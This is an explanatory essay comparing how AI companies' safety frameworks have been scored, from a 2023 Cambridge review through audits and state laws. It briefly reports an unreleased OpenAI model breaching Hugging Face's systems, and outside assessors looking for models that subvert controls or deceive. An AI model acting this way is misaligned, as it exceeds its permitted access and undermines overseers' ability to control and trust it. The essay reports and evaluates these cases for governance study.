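| Company | Cambridge review, 2023 | Stelling and colleagues, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 33% |
| Amazon | 58% | 18% |
| Meta | 48% | 21% |

The two columns measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that company policies got much worse. British officials compiled their list largely from what some AI companies already did or what experts were proposing for them. Stelling and colleagues adapted theirs from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and called it an "aspirational benchmark". They expected low scores because the field is so young.

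Stelling and colleagues also marked more strictly. The Cambridge review gave half marks for a "maybe", whereas Stelling and colleagues gave 25% for a criterion that a company had partially addressed, 50% for one it had addressed moderately well, and 100% only for the highest possible standard. A company that had only partially addressed each criterion could therefore get 50% on the Cambridge scale and 25% on SaferAI's for the same text. Stelling and colleagues also took marks off where a company wrote "may" but could have written "will".

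The subject was also narrower. The government's list included watermarks, channels for reporting flaws, and safety research, and all six companies could report some work on these. The frameworks are about catastrophic risks, and companies have to explain in them how they would recognise such a risk and what they would do about it. This helped Meta, which came last in 2023 but had since published concrete scenarios of how its models might cause a catastrophe. It got the highest score of all 12 companies for modelling risks. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also uses evidence from outside the frameworks, gave Meta only 5%.

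The fall from 82% to 34% can't be read as a decline in Anthropic's policy, because the policy had improved on two subjects where Anderson-Samways and colleagues had criticised the original. By May 2025, in the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic had promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than level 2 protection. It had also promised outside reviews of its compliance about once a year, though these would check only whether it followed its procedures.

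A better way to detect a decline is to apply the same criteria to successive versions of one policy. Stelling and colleagues did this for two companies that revised their frameworks during the study, and both scored lower. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version replaced that figure with a reference to "historical rates". It also newly allowed deployment decisions to consider how little risk a model adds beyond what competitors have already released. Neither company published a clear justification for the changes, though they may have had good reasons or stricter private rules.

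Anthropic gave an explanation when it replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. The new version drops the promise to pause regardless of what other companies do. Two years earlier, Anderson-Samways and colleagues had singled out that commitment as one the rest of the industry should adopt.

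## Evidence from what companies did

### How the other five companies came to publish policies

When the Cambridge scores came out in October 2023, Anthropic was the only one of the six companies that had published a policy on capability scaling. The other five did so within sixteen months.

| Company | Policy | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
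| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |

The Cambridge reviewers had called publishing safety policies the priority, though the dates give little reason to credit them for the policies that followed. OpenAI (2023) dated its framework 18 December, seven weeks after the review, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind were both already preparing their policies in October.

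The Seoul summit is the more likely reason that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published safety frameworks. All six companies were among the sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each signatory without a safety framework promised to publish one. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. They agreed to define those thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the month of that summit.

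Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI also signed at Seoul and later published frameworks, although the Cambridge group had never graded them. But when METR listed twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, only ten of the sixteen original signatories were included. IBM, Mistral and Samsung were among the six missing.

All six graded companies published a policy, compared with four of the ten ungraded signatories. This difference could support grading, but the graded companies would probably have done better than the rest anyway, because the UK government had already picked them out as leaders and three of them had a policy or were preparing one.

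Anthropic (2026) explains this differently, saying that its own policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". This fits OpenAI better than Google DeepMind, which took eight months. It is compatible with the Seoul explanation, since Anthropic's early example could have prompted these two companies to act and the deadline could have prompted the others.

The new policies also varied on when a company would halt development or deployment, the question the government had cared about most. METR found conditions for halting development in five of the six companies' policies. Amazon's policy had conditions only for halting deployment, though its Seoul promise covered both.

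### What happened to the promises to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause, which had set its policy apart in 2023, lasted 29 months. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

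Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Neither promise applies if even one rival is close behind and careless. A promise to pause would disadvantage Anthropic most in that situation, which the company considers likely enough to prepare for.

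Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development. The thresholds had also turned out to be ambiguous. The company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't establish that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the security required at the higher levels might be impossible without their help.

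The argument about careless rivals was just as good in September 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026 the higher levels were closer, and it was easier to see what Anthropic would give up by keeping the promise. Still, a company that doubts it can keep a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to break it quietly. Anthropic published its reasons for withdrawing the promise, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but that gives outsiders no commitment to hold it to.

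Other companies had already made their commitments depend on competitors. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also moved AI-driven persuasion out of the framework, to handle it through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Later that year, Google DeepMind added its allowance for what competitors had already released. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counted Meta, too, among the companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

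In August 2026, OpenAI said it was again rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had determined that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the 2025 framework, a model at a critical threshold needs safeguards during development as well as before release. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, since it followed a failure.

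Smaller changes can also matter. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that its level 3 security had to withstand, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The company called the revision minor. It first put its level 3 safeguards into effect that month.

The same page contains some of the best evidence on whether a company followed its policy. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between tests to six months. Earlier that year, researchers had praised the three-month interval as one of the policy's strengths. They couldn't have discovered the lapses by reading the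 policy, and a company that never checked its own compliance would have had no lapses to report.

Anthropic also says the policy improved its behaviour. To meet its level 3 standard, it built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. This too is the company's own account, though outsiders can at least test the classifiers by trying to get past them.

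### Sending companies a test report

Matthew Gray complained in 2023 that what companies wrote about reporting flaws didn't show readers which company was safer. In February 2024, a researcher working in a personal capacity tested the reporting channels of 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the US or UK government. The researcher reviewed each company's process, sent test reports to see whether it worked, and scored the company out of 20.

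| Company | Cambridge review | Vulnerability test |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 18 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 18 |
| Meta | 48% | 14 |
| Anthropic | 82% | 13 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 12 |
| Amazon | 58% | 6 |

Google, scored separately from Google DeepMind, got all 20 points, as did the chip maker NVIDIA. The ranking is quite different from the Cambridge one, with Meta rising from last to third and Anthropic falling from first to fourth. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all scored below 17, which a company could have earned just by listing a contact email and answering the messages it received. The researcher found every company's press contact within minutes.

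The test result doesn't overturn the Cambridge ranking. The test covered only one of the government's nine areas, worth 6 of the 84 Cambridge points, so Anthropic could deserve first place overall even with a poor reporting system. One person also chose the criteria and awarded the points. The test does show that a written description of a reporting channel is weak evidence of whether the channel works.

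Companies did better with ordinary security flaws than with flaws in a model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). That weakness may have lasted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

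The test required few resources, and anyone could repeat it without a company's permission. Few of the 42 practices can be tested this way. For example, an outsider who tested a company's protection of its model weights without permission would probably be committing a crime.

### Scoring companies on their records

Two larger projects scored companies on a wider range of conduct. In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and scored all 16 companies.

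OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The average was 53%. The six highest scorers were the six companies the Cambridge group had graded, and each scored at least 60%.

Despite the title, the scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Wang and colleagues counted only what a company had itself published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company controlled its own score. As with the Cambridge scores, a company could earn credit for an announcement it never acted on, but not for a promise it kept in private. The researchers acknowledged that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, had required companies to publish anything.

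This matters most for the security of model weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta, got zero. A zero could reflect poor security, but some of the 11 largely don't develop models, and any company may have good security reasons for not describing its defences. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies making such commitments publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what they did to meet each one.

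The Future of Life Institute used a broader range of evidence for its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, the latest as of early December, its staff compiled evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, drawing on company documents, journalism, whistleblowing cases and outside safety tests of the companies' models. They also sent each company 35 questions on topics such as whistleblowing policies and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied.

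Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded the companies. Each expert graded only the subjects they knew and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

The index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed. Amazon and Microsoft were not among the nine companies graded, so the index can't be used to check the middle of the Cambridge ranking. It covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

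The index is most useful where it compares a policy with behaviour. The Future of Life Institute reported that Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on paper, but that the company had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise Meta. The institute also urged OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before, rather than after, staff adopted it widely. Someone who read only the companies' safety policies would probably have missed both problems.

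Some indicators measure agreement with the institute more than safety. A company scores higher if it answers the institute's survey or has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe, but a careful developer might have declined to do either.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledged a more serious weakness. Its staff could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. They also could not assess how well companies protected model weights, so they left that subject out. Wang and colleagues had included it and given companies a zero if they disclosed nothing, but neither approach shows whether anyone could steal the weights.

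### Letting outsiders in

An examiner needs access to a company's private records to answer questions like that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed giving independent auditors such access. The auditors would check a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Jaime Sevilla, one of the paper's many authors, had been a scorer on the Cambridge review.

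The auditors would see records of how a company trained its models, divided its computing power and made decisions about safety. They could also examine the inner workings of models and interview staff. With this access, they could have settled several questions that the Cambridge scorers had to leave open. They could have asked Anthropic whether it audited its training data, instead of scoring the company on its lack of a statement. They could also have checked who was able to copy OpenAI's model weights, or whether Microsoft's safety board had ever stopped a release.

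Brundage and colleagues described four levels of assurance. They equated the lowest with the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can judge little beyond a particular system. At the second level, auditors examine the whole company, see more private information and rely less on the company's word. The researchers wanted the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

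An auditor with access to a company's records still has a reason to be lenient if it depends on the company for fees, and its findings can go out of date within days when the company changes its model. Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted auditors to disclose their financial ties and findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. Several of the authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the idea, but this doesn't affect the argument for seeing the records.

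OpenAI began a limited version in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would place staff inside the company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. OpenAI agreed that they could publicly explain the limits of their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

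These assessors will see far more than the Cambridge scorers did, but OpenAI has agreed to the terms and can decline to repeat the exercise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the programme fell far short of what the company had promised.

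State laws leave companies less choice. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, in the law's words, as quoted by METR. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

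Someone scoring these frameworks would still rely on what companies chose to write. But it is now illegal for a Californian company to ignore its framework, which in 2023 would only have meant breaking a promise. Regulators also learn of incidents that a company might never have mentioned in a policy. But a duty to comply makes precise promises riskier, so companies may prefer vague ones.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets requirements in California and the European Union, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Commitments that go beyond the law may therefore stay as easy to withdraw as the promise to pause was.

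Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, more than four years after the Cambridge reviewers urged companies to share more with outside auditors.
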